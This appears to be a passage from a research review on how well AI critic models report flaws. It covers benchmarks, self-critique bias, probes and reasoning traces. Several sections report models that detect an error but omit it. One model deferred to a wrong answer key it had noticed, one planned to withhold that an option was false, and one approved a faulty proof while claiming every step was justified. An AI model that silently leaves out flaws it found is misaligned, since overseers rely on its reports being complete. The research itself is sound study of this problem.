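Two benchmarks are named CriticBench. Luo and colleagues (2023) built one from three reasoning tasks, and Lin and colleagues (2024) built the other from five. In both, a critic writes a critique of a model's answer and gives a verdict on whether the answer is correct. The critique counts as good if the verdict is right, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *RealCritic*. A critic that correctly marks an answer as wrong therefore gets full marks even if it names only one of five flaws, or no real flaw.

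Tang and colleagues had people rate critiques from Lin's benchmark. The raters judged 30.1% of the critiques to be poor, but most of these (26.0% of the total) had the right verdict and so counted as good under the benchmark's scoring. Critiques with the right verdict were not rated better in this sample. The raters judged 68% of them to be good, compared with 78% of those with a wrong verdict, though fewer than a fifth of the critiques had a wrong verdict.

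Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, found a similar problem when they collected GPT-4's arguments about whether programs worked. Of 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, 323 had problems that annotators could point to. (Some of the prompts had already implied the verdict, so GPT-4 hadn't always worked it out for itself.)

Verdict tests do at least include correct answers, so a critic loses marks if it objects to everything.

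### The first wrong step

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more demanding. The critic has to find the first wrong step in a model-written solution to a maths problem, and its answer must match the step that people marked. Finding or missing later errors does not affect the score, so a critic that names only the first of five errors gets full marks.

ProcessBench tests only whether a critic can find the first error in a solution. This is reasonable because if step 3 produces a wrong number, every step that uses the number will be wrong too, and people may disagree about which later steps contain new errors. But it means that ProcessBench can't measure completeness. *RefCritic* (2025) reports an average score of 77 for its best critic, which reflects how often that critic finds the first error, but not how many of the later errors it would report.

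Those later errors can matter to whoever has to fix the solution. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) gave GPT-5's critiques to the models that had written some of the ProcessBench solutions. It found signs of correction when a critique pointed to the passage people had marked as wrong, but not when it pointed elsewhere. A critique that leaves out a second, independent error may therefore do nothing to get it fixed.

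*ExComm* (2026) adapts the ProcessBench prompt to review teams of AI agents, and tells the critic to ignore minor tool errors. The critic could therefore detect such an error and correctly leave it out of its report.

### Corrected answers

In RealCritic, the critic writes a critique and then a corrected answer, and the score is the share of corrected answers that are right. The benchmark has 2,093 test items from eight existing question sets, five in mathematics and three multiple-choice sets on science and other subjects.

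A critic that names only one of five flaws can get full marks if fixing that flaw gives the right result. This scoring rewards finding flaws that affect the result, which is better than treating a clumsy explanation as equal to an error that makes the answer wrong. But a critic that names all five flaws gets no marks if it makes a mistake in the correction.

A model could also ignore the original answer, solve the problem from scratch and add plausible criticism. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. Even so, a correct final answer shows that the model can solve the problem, but is only indirect evidence that the critique identified what was wrong.

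### Scoring what the critique says

In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored the text of the critique itself. They collected answers from models of varying ability on nine tasks, including translation, summarising, general chat, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 drafted a reference critique of each answer, with access to the correct solution in mathematics and coding, and people revised the drafts. GPT-4 then compared each critic's critique with the reference and scored it from 1 to 10, with the reference counting as 8.

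The marking scheme has no fixed penalty for a missed flaw. A critic that names one flaw out of five will presumably lose marks, but GPT-4 sets the deduction, and good advice about that one flaw could make up for some of the omissions. A score of 6 might mean that a critique is incomplete, vague or partly wrong.

The references make the marking more reliable. GPT-4's ratings of critiques had a correlation with people's ratings of 66 with the references and 47 without them, where 100 means perfect agreement. People's ratings had an average correlation of 79. However, GPT-4 drafted the references, marked the critiques and was also one of the critics being marked. It came first for feedback on single answers, with 7.84 to Claude Instant's 5.88, and some of that lead may come from its critiques resembling the references it drafted.

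Lan and colleagues also had annotators sort the failures in the critiques into types. The most common failure in feedback was "missing errors", ahead of false objections and wordy or irrelevant comments. This is some of the most direct evidence that critics leave flaws out, but the label covers both feedback that misses errors and feedback with missing or poor suggestions for fixing them. A critique that named every flaw but gave bad advice would still get this label, so the result doesn't show how often the critics left flaws out.

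Better answers were slightly harder to criticise, with the critics' average score falling from 5.14 on low-quality answers to 4.66 on high-quality ones. Annotators classed 75% of the errors in low-quality answers as obvious and 9% as subtle, compared with 20% and 48% in high-quality answers. The score fell only a little despite this large change in the kind of error, which fits the modest effect of subtlety in the experiments with planted errors in papers.

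### Five sets of answers that experts checked

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws to test whether a critic that rejects an answer has found what is wrong with it. The benchmark consists of five datasets, each with expert notes on the errors.

Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical questions with GPT-4's answers. The researchers selected the questions so that about 80% of the answers were wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. GPQA Diamond Plus has graduate-level science questions with misleading solutions. GPT-4 drafted the solutions, and experts, most with doctorates, edited them to make the errors harder for non-experts to notice. For Modified TheoremQA, GPT-4 planted errors in solutions to questions in mathematics, science and finance, and the researchers checked and revised them.

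Python650 contains 648 programming problems, half with a correct program and half with a program containing a bug that GPT-4 had planted and then failed to recognise. Annotators also reviewed arguments for and against each program, and in most of the tests, critics have to find the flaws in these arguments. The fifth dataset, CELS, has 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. At least two experts checked every sentence.

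For a conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows how often the best model named the same error as the experts.

| Dataset | What the critic has to name | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | The problem the main reviewer described | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | The first error | 69.1% | 78.5% |
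| Modified TheoremQA | The first error | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| Python650, misleading arguments | The problem an annotator described | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Python650, right verdict for wrong reasons | The problem an annotator described | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| CELS, law | The error in each flawed sentence | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| CELS, Lojban | The error in each flawed sentence | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| CELS, surgery | The error in each flawed sentence | 81.9% | 84.6% |

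The last column gives human experts' scores, except for GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA, where it gives o3's score when the researchers showed it the correct solution next to the flawed one. On GPQA Diamond Plus, this score was about nine percentage points higher than the best unaided model's, so models miss some errors that they can recognise when they have a correct solution to compare with. But o3 still disagreed with the experts in about a fifth of cases. Some of these are probably real disagreements about which error comes first, and the same problem could affect ProcessBench.

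The human scores also show how much experts disagree. On Adversarial MedQA, a clinician named the same problem as the main reviewer only about a third of the time. The clinician may have named other real problems, but the benchmark gives no credit for those, whether a clinician or an AI critic names them.

Critics' verdicts were again a poor guide to how well they could name errors. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o separated correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at naming the error. Critics did worst on arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the conclusion is wrong, presumably because a wrong conclusion shows that the argument contains an error.

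In the first three datasets, a critic can get full marks for naming one error. CELS scores each flawed sentence separately, so a critic that identified the error in one flawed sentence out of five would score 20%. According to the counts in the extended paper, CELS arguments contain an average of 2.7 flawed sentences in surgery, 4.9 in law and 5.7 in Lojban.

This makes CELS the closest of the five to a test of recall, but the critic must label every sentence, so it can't stop after the most obvious flaw. The scores are therefore probably closer to a detection rate than to the share of flaws the same model would report in an ordinary critique.

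CELS also leaves out sentences that experts disagreed about. In surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. Some of the 479 may be fine, but others presumably contain flaws that one expert overlooked. If so, the remaining flaws are, on average, easier to notice than the full set.

### Every wrong section

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of recall on AI-written answers. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long answers from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers split each answer into sections, 16 on average. They had people with postgraduate degrees mark every section that contained an error, and they prompted the critic to identify all of them.

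If an answer has five wrong sections and the critic correctly names one, its precision is 100%, its recall is 20% and its F<sub>1</sub> is 0.33. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest recall, 57%, with a precision of 37%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, had a recall of only 28%. These models are old, and newer ones should do much better.

DeltaBench counts flawed sections rather than individual flaws, so a section with three errors counts once. Its recall scores also don't show whether the critic correctly identified what was wrong with a section it flagged.

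Scores fell as the answers got longer. He and colleagues also tested process reward models, which score each section instead of writing a critique. These did worse overall, but length affected them less. The researchers attribute the smaller effect of length to these models judging the sections in order rather than the whole answer at once. Splitting code into smaller pieces similarly helped critics find security flaws.

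For the process reward models, the researchers also used a measure that shows how easily a score can hide omissions. They took the *k* sections that a model rated worst, and calculated

hit rate at *k* = wrong sections among those *k* ÷ the smaller of *k* and the number of wrong sections

If an answer has five wrong sections and a model finds one of them, it scores 100% (1/1) with *k* = 1 but only 20% (1/5) with *k* = 5. The best model's hit rate was 49% at *k* = 1 and 83% at *k* = 5, but the second figure also includes answers with fewer than five wrong sections, where the model had more guesses than there were wrong sections to find.

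Some 2026 benchmarks also score several flaws per item. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests models on financial documents, including 56 in English that contain 198 errors, or about 3.5 each. A critic that found exactly one error in each document would have a recall of 28%. The models' recall was mostly below 50%, although letting them reason first raised one model's F<sub>1</sub> from 24% to 45%. The documents came from financial websites, so the results may not carry over to AI-written answers.

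Newer benchmarks don't always put more weight on completeness. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to faulty premises in requests for recommendations. It covers ten types of error and how models handle them, but each item has one main error, so a high score doesn't show that a critic would report a second.

### Models as critics of their own answers

Critic models often review their own answers. Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different ability both to summarise part of a text and to criticise summaries, so each critic had the same knowledge as the writer. The more capable models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they were still generally better than the less capable ones at criticising their own. The trend was similar but less consistent on synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. Only the larger models could use their critiques to improve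 their summaries.

These results don't show that larger models reported more of the flaws in each summary. The task was to point out a flaw, and in the addition task a critique named one wrong digit. A model could do very well by naming one real flaw in every summary it wrote, even if it left out many others.

In the same study, readers given model-written critiques found the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries about 50% more often than readers without critiques. In the main experiment, assisted readers reported about 50% more flaws in total than unassisted readers. They took about as many flaws directly from the model as the unassisted readers found in total, so they found only about half as many by themselves as the unassisted readers did. The model had presumably named some of the flaws they would have found anyway, but they may also have searched less carefully, which would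 make them less likely to catch a flaw that the critic leaves out.

Later work gives mixed results on whether models benefit from criticising themselves. In CriticEval, models corrected 14.4% of wrong answers in mathematics and coding without any feedback, 13.0% with their own feedback and 43.7% with the human-revised feedback. GPT-4 had seen the correct solutions when it drafted that feedback, so the feedback may have revealed some of the answers. Of the models Tang and colleagues compared, only o1-mini improved its answers by criticising them. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved over repeated rounds, with smaller gains in later rounds. Training models to reason seems to have helped, but none of these results shows how many flaws a model reported.

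Models also tend to be worse at criticising their own answers than other models' answers. On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

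This doesn't prove that models are lenient towards themselves. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe may include that error in its answer, and then fail to detect it for the same reason. It would also fail to detect the error if someone else had written the answer.

### The same error under another name

To separate ignorance from leniency, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one, the error appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to mistakes that models had made in long mathematical solutions. Tsui measured how often the model reached the right answer from each position, and defined its blind spot as

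blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that recovers from 56% of the errors in users' messages and 36% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of about 35%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The models could correct many of these errors, but often didn't when the errors appeared in their own replies.

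Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which consists mostly of polished answers with few examples of mid-answer corrections. Fine-tuning a small model on 5,306 reasoning traces that contain such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

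However, Tsui scored the final answer, so a model that works around an error without mentioning it gets full credit. For a critic, that would be an omission, because the reader would never learn of the error.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They counted a success only if the model explicitly named and rejected the claim. The table shows how often the models did so in some of these tests, each with 30 problems.

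| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53% | 50% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, maths | 77% | 93% | 93% |

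Chen and colleagues report that the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the low figures in the first column don't mean that the models failed to detect the errors. In these cases, the models could have recognised the flaw, and probably had, but left it out of their reports.

The comparison also changes more than the apparent source of the claim, because repeating one sentence from a long piece of reasoning directs the model to that sentence, just as a direct question about a flaw does. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B by marking off the repeated claim without giving it a new source. Marking it off accounted for part of the improvement, and the source label added more. The source clearly mattered for Llama-3.3-70B too, because repeating the claim as tool output raised its rate in maths by only three percentage points.

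Nor do these rates show how often a model would reject a true claim in the same position.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by including correct work. Models wrote patches for real software projects and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the researchers ran tests to see which worked. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as text from the user, models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. When they wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, this fell to 89%, mainly because they gave broken patches higher ratings. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling the model that the patch was its own had little effect, so the bias didn't come simply from knowing who wrote it.

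These are ratings rather than critiques, so they don't show which flaws a model would have named. But they suggest that a model should review its own work in a new conversation, where it appears as someone else's text.

A new conversation can't help with errors the model can't recognise, and those may be the majority. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made by themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% blind spot is therefore a poor guide to how many of its own mistakes a model could report in practice. To catch most of them, the model may need information it doesn't have, or a reviewer that doesn't make the same mistakes.

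## Comparing a critique with what the model knows by other measures

A critique can't show whether the critic detected the flaws it left out, so researchers have looked for evidence in models' verdicts, their internal activations and the reasoning they write before answering.

### Measuring the discriminator-critique gap

Saunders and colleagues trained the models that wrote and criticised summaries to give verdicts on them too, so anything a model had learned that could support a verdict was also available for a critique. It's hard to compare the two directly, because a verdict is a yes or a no and a critique is a piece of text, so the researchers used both for the same job, which was to pick the better of two answers:

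1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. The researchers ask the model whether each answer has a flaw, and pick the answer for which it gives "yes" the lower probability.
3. The model writes one critique of each answer, even if it rates the answer as perfect. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers pick the answer with the less severe flaw. An invalid critique counts as finding nothing.
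4. People rate the quality of the picked answers. The discriminator-critique gap is the average quality of the answers picked by verdict minus the average quality of those picked by critique.

The numbers in this example are invented, with quality on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Quality of A and B | Model's probability of a flaw in A and B | Severity of the flaw named in A and B | Picked by verdict | Picked by critique |
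|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | none and major | A (6) | A (6) |
| 2 | 5 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.7 | minor and none | A (5) | B (2) |
| 3 | 4 and 6 | 0.6 and 0.3 | medium and minor | B (6) | B (6) |

The answers picked by verdict average 5.67 (17/3) in quality and those picked by critique average 4.67 (14/3), a gap of 1. The entire gap comes from question 2, where the model rated answer B as probably flawed but failed to produce a valid criticism of it.

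The gap is an average, so failures in opposite directions cancel out. If choosing by the verdict gave a 2 on a fourth question and choosing by the critiques gave a 5, both averages would be 19/4 and the gap would be zero, even though the model would still have failed to name the flaw in question 2.

The gap also doesn't measure recall, because one valid and severe complaint is enough to reject an answer. A positive gap suggests that critiques leave something out, but a gap of zero doesn't show that they are complete.

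### Results on summaries and artificial tasks

On summaries, choosing answers by the verdicts gave better answers than choosing them by the critiques. This gap showed no trend as models became more capable, even though the more capable models wrote more helpful critiques. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may have "relevant knowledge they cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

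The researchers also ran the test on artificial tasks, where a program can check both the answers and the critiques. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula is true. A critique for this task names a clause that the answer makes false.

The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions, meaning that choosing answers by the critiques gave better results than choosing them by the verdicts. Each RACE critique consists of a claim that one answer is wrong and another is right. For most of the artificial tasks, the gap may shrink as models improve, but for RACE the trend was the opposite.

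### Other explanations for the gap

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the verdicts on summaries may be based partly on a writing style typical of careless authors. If so, the gap doesn't show that the critiques withhold flaws.

Writing style can't explain the positive gap in 3-SAT, where every answer is a list of trues and falses. But the model might still judge that a set of values is unlikely to satisfy a long formula without working out which clause fails. People make similar judgements. The researchers' example is that most of us can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but would struggle to explain why a particular cat isn't a dog.

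Another problem favours the critiques. A person or a program checks each one before the pick, so a model can guess at a flaw and let the checker find out whether the guess is right. Suppose one of two answers is wrong, and a model that can't tell which still has a chance *g* of naming a real error in the wrong one by luck. A lucky guess identifies the wrong answer, and otherwise the pick is random, so

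chance of picking the right answer = *g* + (1 − *g*) ÷ 2

With *g* = 0.2, the critiques give the right answer 60% of the time, while an uninformed verdict gives it 50% of the time. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this advantage helps explain the negative gaps, and that critiques would do worse than verdicts if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this on the artificial tasks. The advantage can't explain the positive gap on summaries, where the critiques had the same help and still did worse than verdicts.

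Some of the positive gap comes from allowing only one critique per answer. When people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, they picked better answers, though apparently not as good as those picked by verdict. Extra critiques often repeat the same obvious point. One published sample, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, has "principals" where it should have "principles". The model wrote eight critiques of it, and after the researchers removed duplicates, all five that remained were about that word.

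In a further test without human judges, Saunders and colleagues used the model's own scores to pick the honest summary from pairs in which the other summary had a deliberately hidden flaw. Asking the model directly for a verdict worked better than having it write critiques and score how helpful they were, however many critiques it wrote. In the assistance experiment that produced such pairs, the same person wrote both summaries, so differences in style between authors probably don't explain this result. The helpfulness score might explain it, because a valid nitpick may have scored higher than a severe flaw. An honest summary with a spelling mistake could then lose to a misleading one with no spelling mistakes.

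Verdicts can also understate what a model can detect. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. A model trained on people's verdicts would learn to call code with that hole safe, while a critic might describe the hole clearly enough for a person to confirm it.

### Verdicts and reasons in newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of this measurement on current models. Several newer studies compare models' verdicts with the reasons they give, but none compares the picks made using verdicts with those made using critiques.

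In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models which of two answers was better and had each model list its reasons. They split human experts' explanations of the same choices into separate points and measured the share of those points that each model's list matched. Each reason could match only one point.

One prompt asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred answer B and made four points, including that answer A never names the game and goes over the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred B, but o3 matched three of the expert's points and o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which said the advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't check their length.

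Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini gave similarly accurate verdicts, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. The best models matched only about 40%. This figure only approximates recall, because the experts' points include strengths as well as flaws, and a model allowed five reasons couldn't match all seven points on the longest lists.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models in several languages, reports a similar figure from a different method. It estimates how far a judge's written explanation implies each sentence of a human's explanation. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 39.3 out of 100. When a judge gave a wrong verdict, people who read only its explanation inferred that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one only 2% of the time. So these explanations rarely contained a better judgement than the verdict.

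The other 60% can't be assumed to be flaws that the models detected but didn't report, because a model can reach the right verdict on superficial grounds, as the o3-mini example suggests. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives a clearer case, in which two sampled judgements of the same pair of answers both chose the right one. One identified the decisive error, a wrong conversion in the rejected answer, while the other called the wrongly converted figure correct and based its choice mostly on presentation.

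### Probes that detect planted errors

Researchers can use a probe to look for signs of detection in a model's activations without asking the model anything. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, generated 500 arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. They supplied the earlier steps as though the model had already answered them, and in some versions replaced one result with a wrong one, such as a result that was one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They trained probes on the activations of four small open models to tell the clean versions from the corrupted ones. They tested one of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

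Each probe's result is an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen corrupted example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two corrupted examples score 0.5 and 0.9, and three clean ones score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The corrupted example has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

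The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.98. The best of six measures of the model's uncertainty about its next words reached only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. With reasoning switched off, none of the four models expressed doubt in any of its 258 replies.

Goel and colleagues ran two checks on whether the probes had merely memorised the test material. In one, they kept all versions of a problem out of the training data and tested the probe on that problem, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. In the other, they trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and model.

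These checks don't rule out that the probes were responding to unusual numbers. All the problems came from 12 templates with fixed sets of values, so a probe could learn roughly what a correct result looks like without the model having checked the arithmetic. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, a probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0, where the model has represented each word or digit but hasn't yet related them to each other. The probe could therefore get most of the separation just from which words and digits appeared in the prompt. Later layers added some separation, though, and an error of one is hard to recognise from its size alone, so surface cues may not be the whole explanation.

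The same probes couldn't predict which errors would make the model's final answer wrong. Goel and colleagues took the corrupted problems that the model got wrong but had answered correctly in their clean version, and compared them with the other corrupted problems. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. However, the test was small, because the models answered only 23% to 31% of the clean problems correctly. The published figures imply about 86 problems per condition, so each model had at most about 27 right answers that an error could change.

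It is also unclear how much the models' silence means, partly because nobody asked them to check the earlier steps. In some runs the researchers asked for a confidence score, but that is different from asking for flaws, and the scores bunched at the two ends of the scale and didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The replies were also short, which left little room to express doubt. Qwen3-4B averaged about 18 tokens (words or parts of words) with reasoning off. Finally, the wrong result appeared in the model's own earlier replies, and other experiments have found that models are especially unlikely to object to errors there.

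The paper shows that small models can carry information that distinguishes a prompt with an error from a clean one, yet continue without mentioning the error. A critic is told to comment, so the result is weak evidence of how often a critic would leave the error out.

### Probes that predict a model's own mistakes

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on errors that models made themselves. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, nine open models solved maths problems step by step, and the probes predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC on new problems was about 0.95. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating out of 5, the average was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

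The two studies trained their probes to detect different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that probes can't predict failure. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs directly on whether the answer was wrong. Goel and colleagues trained theirs to recognise a planted error, then checked whether the same score also predicted a wrong answer.

The 0.95 figure is also the best case. The AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85 for the four other models that the researchers tested on new problems. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, the paper reports 0.80 in a separate analysis of 89 solutions.

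A probe could predict wrong answers just by recognising hard problems. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In three of the four non-reasoning models they list, wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty. But each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems, and the difference disappeared in the one reasoning model they tested, a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

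The activations after the first step of a solution predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, before any error had appeared in the text, according to the researchers. A classifier that counted the words in that step reached only 0.59, though a better text classifier might have scored higher. A model can't detect a mistake it hasn't made yet, so this early signal must be something more general, such as a sign that the solution has started badly. For a critic, that is closer to an overall judgment of the solution than to a specific flaw it could report.

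When the researchers used the signal to choose which solutions the model should redo, accuracy fell by three percentage points. Even when they had the model redo only the solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

### Whether decodable information counts as knowledge

Both papers describe these results as models knowing something they don't say. The results may not show this, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Similarly, a classifier trained to find nodules in a chest x-ray shows only that the pixels contain the information needed to find them. A prompt with a planted error contains everything needed to find the error, and some of that information will still be present after the model has processed the prompt.

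A model can also read an error without noticing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model was asked to sign off on a mathematical proof with one faulty step, which relied on a weaker condition than the argument needed. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step with the correct condition, without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have reconstructed the familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. Even so, a probe might have found the weaker condition in its activations.

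A stricter standard would require the information to affect what the model does. By that standard, the evidence from both papers is weak. Goel and colleagues had the models replace the result before the step where the probe raised an alarm. The probe's alarms fell from 96–100% of cases to 32–39%, but the models' answers didn't get more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tried to push the activations away from the direction that signalled an error, and accuracy rose by at most four points. They describe the probe as able to detect errors but not correct them.

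Phan and colleagues, who planted arithmetic slips in models' reasoning, have better evidence of this kind. They calculated the average difference in activations between runs where a model silently recovered from a slip and runs without one. Adding this difference to the activations while models worked on other error-detection tasks made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Models also recovered silently when the problems were new and unpublished, and when the question was hidden so that they had only the corrupted reasoning to work from. So they weren't just remembering the answers or solving the problems again from the beginning.

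Even this doesn't show that the model had identified a particular mistake. The added activations most strongly promoted words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait", which suggests that the activations may encourage objections in general.

The most useful standard for a critic is whether the model can say what the flaw is when asked. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, came close to testing this with maths problems that had become unanswerable, for example because a necessary fact was missing. They told five open reasoning models to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem couldn't be solved. On one test set, the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems.

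The researchers then interrupted failed attempts partway through and asked for an answer. In more than half of the runs where the model had been repeating itself, it answered "I don't know" at one or more of the stopping points. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and its explanation was often right, but that question reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

A later experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Liu and colleagues used a probe to monitor the reasoning for signs that a problem was unanswerable, and intervened to encourage the model to say so. For the weakest model, the share of unanswerable problems on which it gave a correct reason for not answering rose from 14% to 53%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one percentage point, so it hadn't just become more likely to object in general. Some of the improvement may come from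 flaws the model detected only because the intervention made it look again. But the model could clearly name many of the flaws it had left out.

This standard doesn't count flaws that a model registers but can't put into words against a critic's reporting rate, because the critic couldn't include them even if instructed to report everything. Saunders and colleagues list such cases as a limitation of critiques in general, and these flaws may be among the most important for safety. A probe could still help with them by prompting a second review.

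### Flaws named in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace could provide more direct evidence, because if a flaw appears in the trace but not in the critique, the model didn't simply overlook it. No published study seems to compare a critic's traces with its final critiques flaw by flaw, so the nearest evidence comes from models answering questions.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, Young searched both the trace and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

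| Where the hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The final answer contained such words in only 3,402 (37%) of the 9,222 cases where the trace did. The share of cases with the words only in the trace was 20% for Qwen3.5-27B but 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

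The 37% isn't a reporting rate for flaws, because a hint is an influence on the answer and the models weren't told to report it. Some of the search words, such as "pattern" and "source", could also turn up in a long trace for other reasons. Many of the answers were a single letter, which left no room to mention a hint.

A few individual traces are closer to what a study of critics would look for. In an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that answer A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, and decided to go along with the key. Its whole reply was "C", without mentioning the error it had identified in the key. In another trace, GPT-OSS-120B planned not to "explicitly state 'D is false'" in its answer, "to avoid confusion". These cases show that a model can note a flaw in its trace and then deliberately omit it from its answer, but they don't show how often a critic would do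 so.

Unanswerable maths problems provide similar examples. Liu and colleagues describe a model that had to calculate with an undefined operation. In its trace, the model wrote that the problem might lack information, then considered whether the operation was associative, and continued like this without reaching an answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes reasoning models that wrote at great length about problems with a missing fact, and in one case based an answer on an assumption the model had made. The ordinary models in its examples soon pointed out what was missing.

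If a study did find a flaw in a critic's trace but not in its critique, the significance of the omission would depend on the content of the trace. It would be strong evidence of detection if the trace included the flaw's location and a correct explanation, and the model still identified it as a flaw at the end. But a model may raise a possible flaw, check it and wrongly decide that it's fine. Its critique would then be an honest report of a mistaken judgement.

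The reporting rate could depend heavily on whether flaws that the model mentions but dismisses count as detected. Suppose a model mentions 8 of 10 planted flaws in its trace but dismisses 2 of them as harmless, and its critique reports 5 of the other 6. If every mention counts as detection, the reporting rate is 5/8, or 0.63. If only the flaws it didn't dismiss count, the rate is 5/6, or 0.83.

Researchers would again need flawless work for comparison, because a model that lists 40 suspected flaws in every document will name some of the planted ones by chance. A good critic should also leave most of those suspicions out of its critique.

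Even then, the trace might not show why the model left the flaw out. To find out, researchers can give the critic the same work again with different instructions and check whether the new critique includes the flaw.

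## Experiments that change what the critic is asked to report

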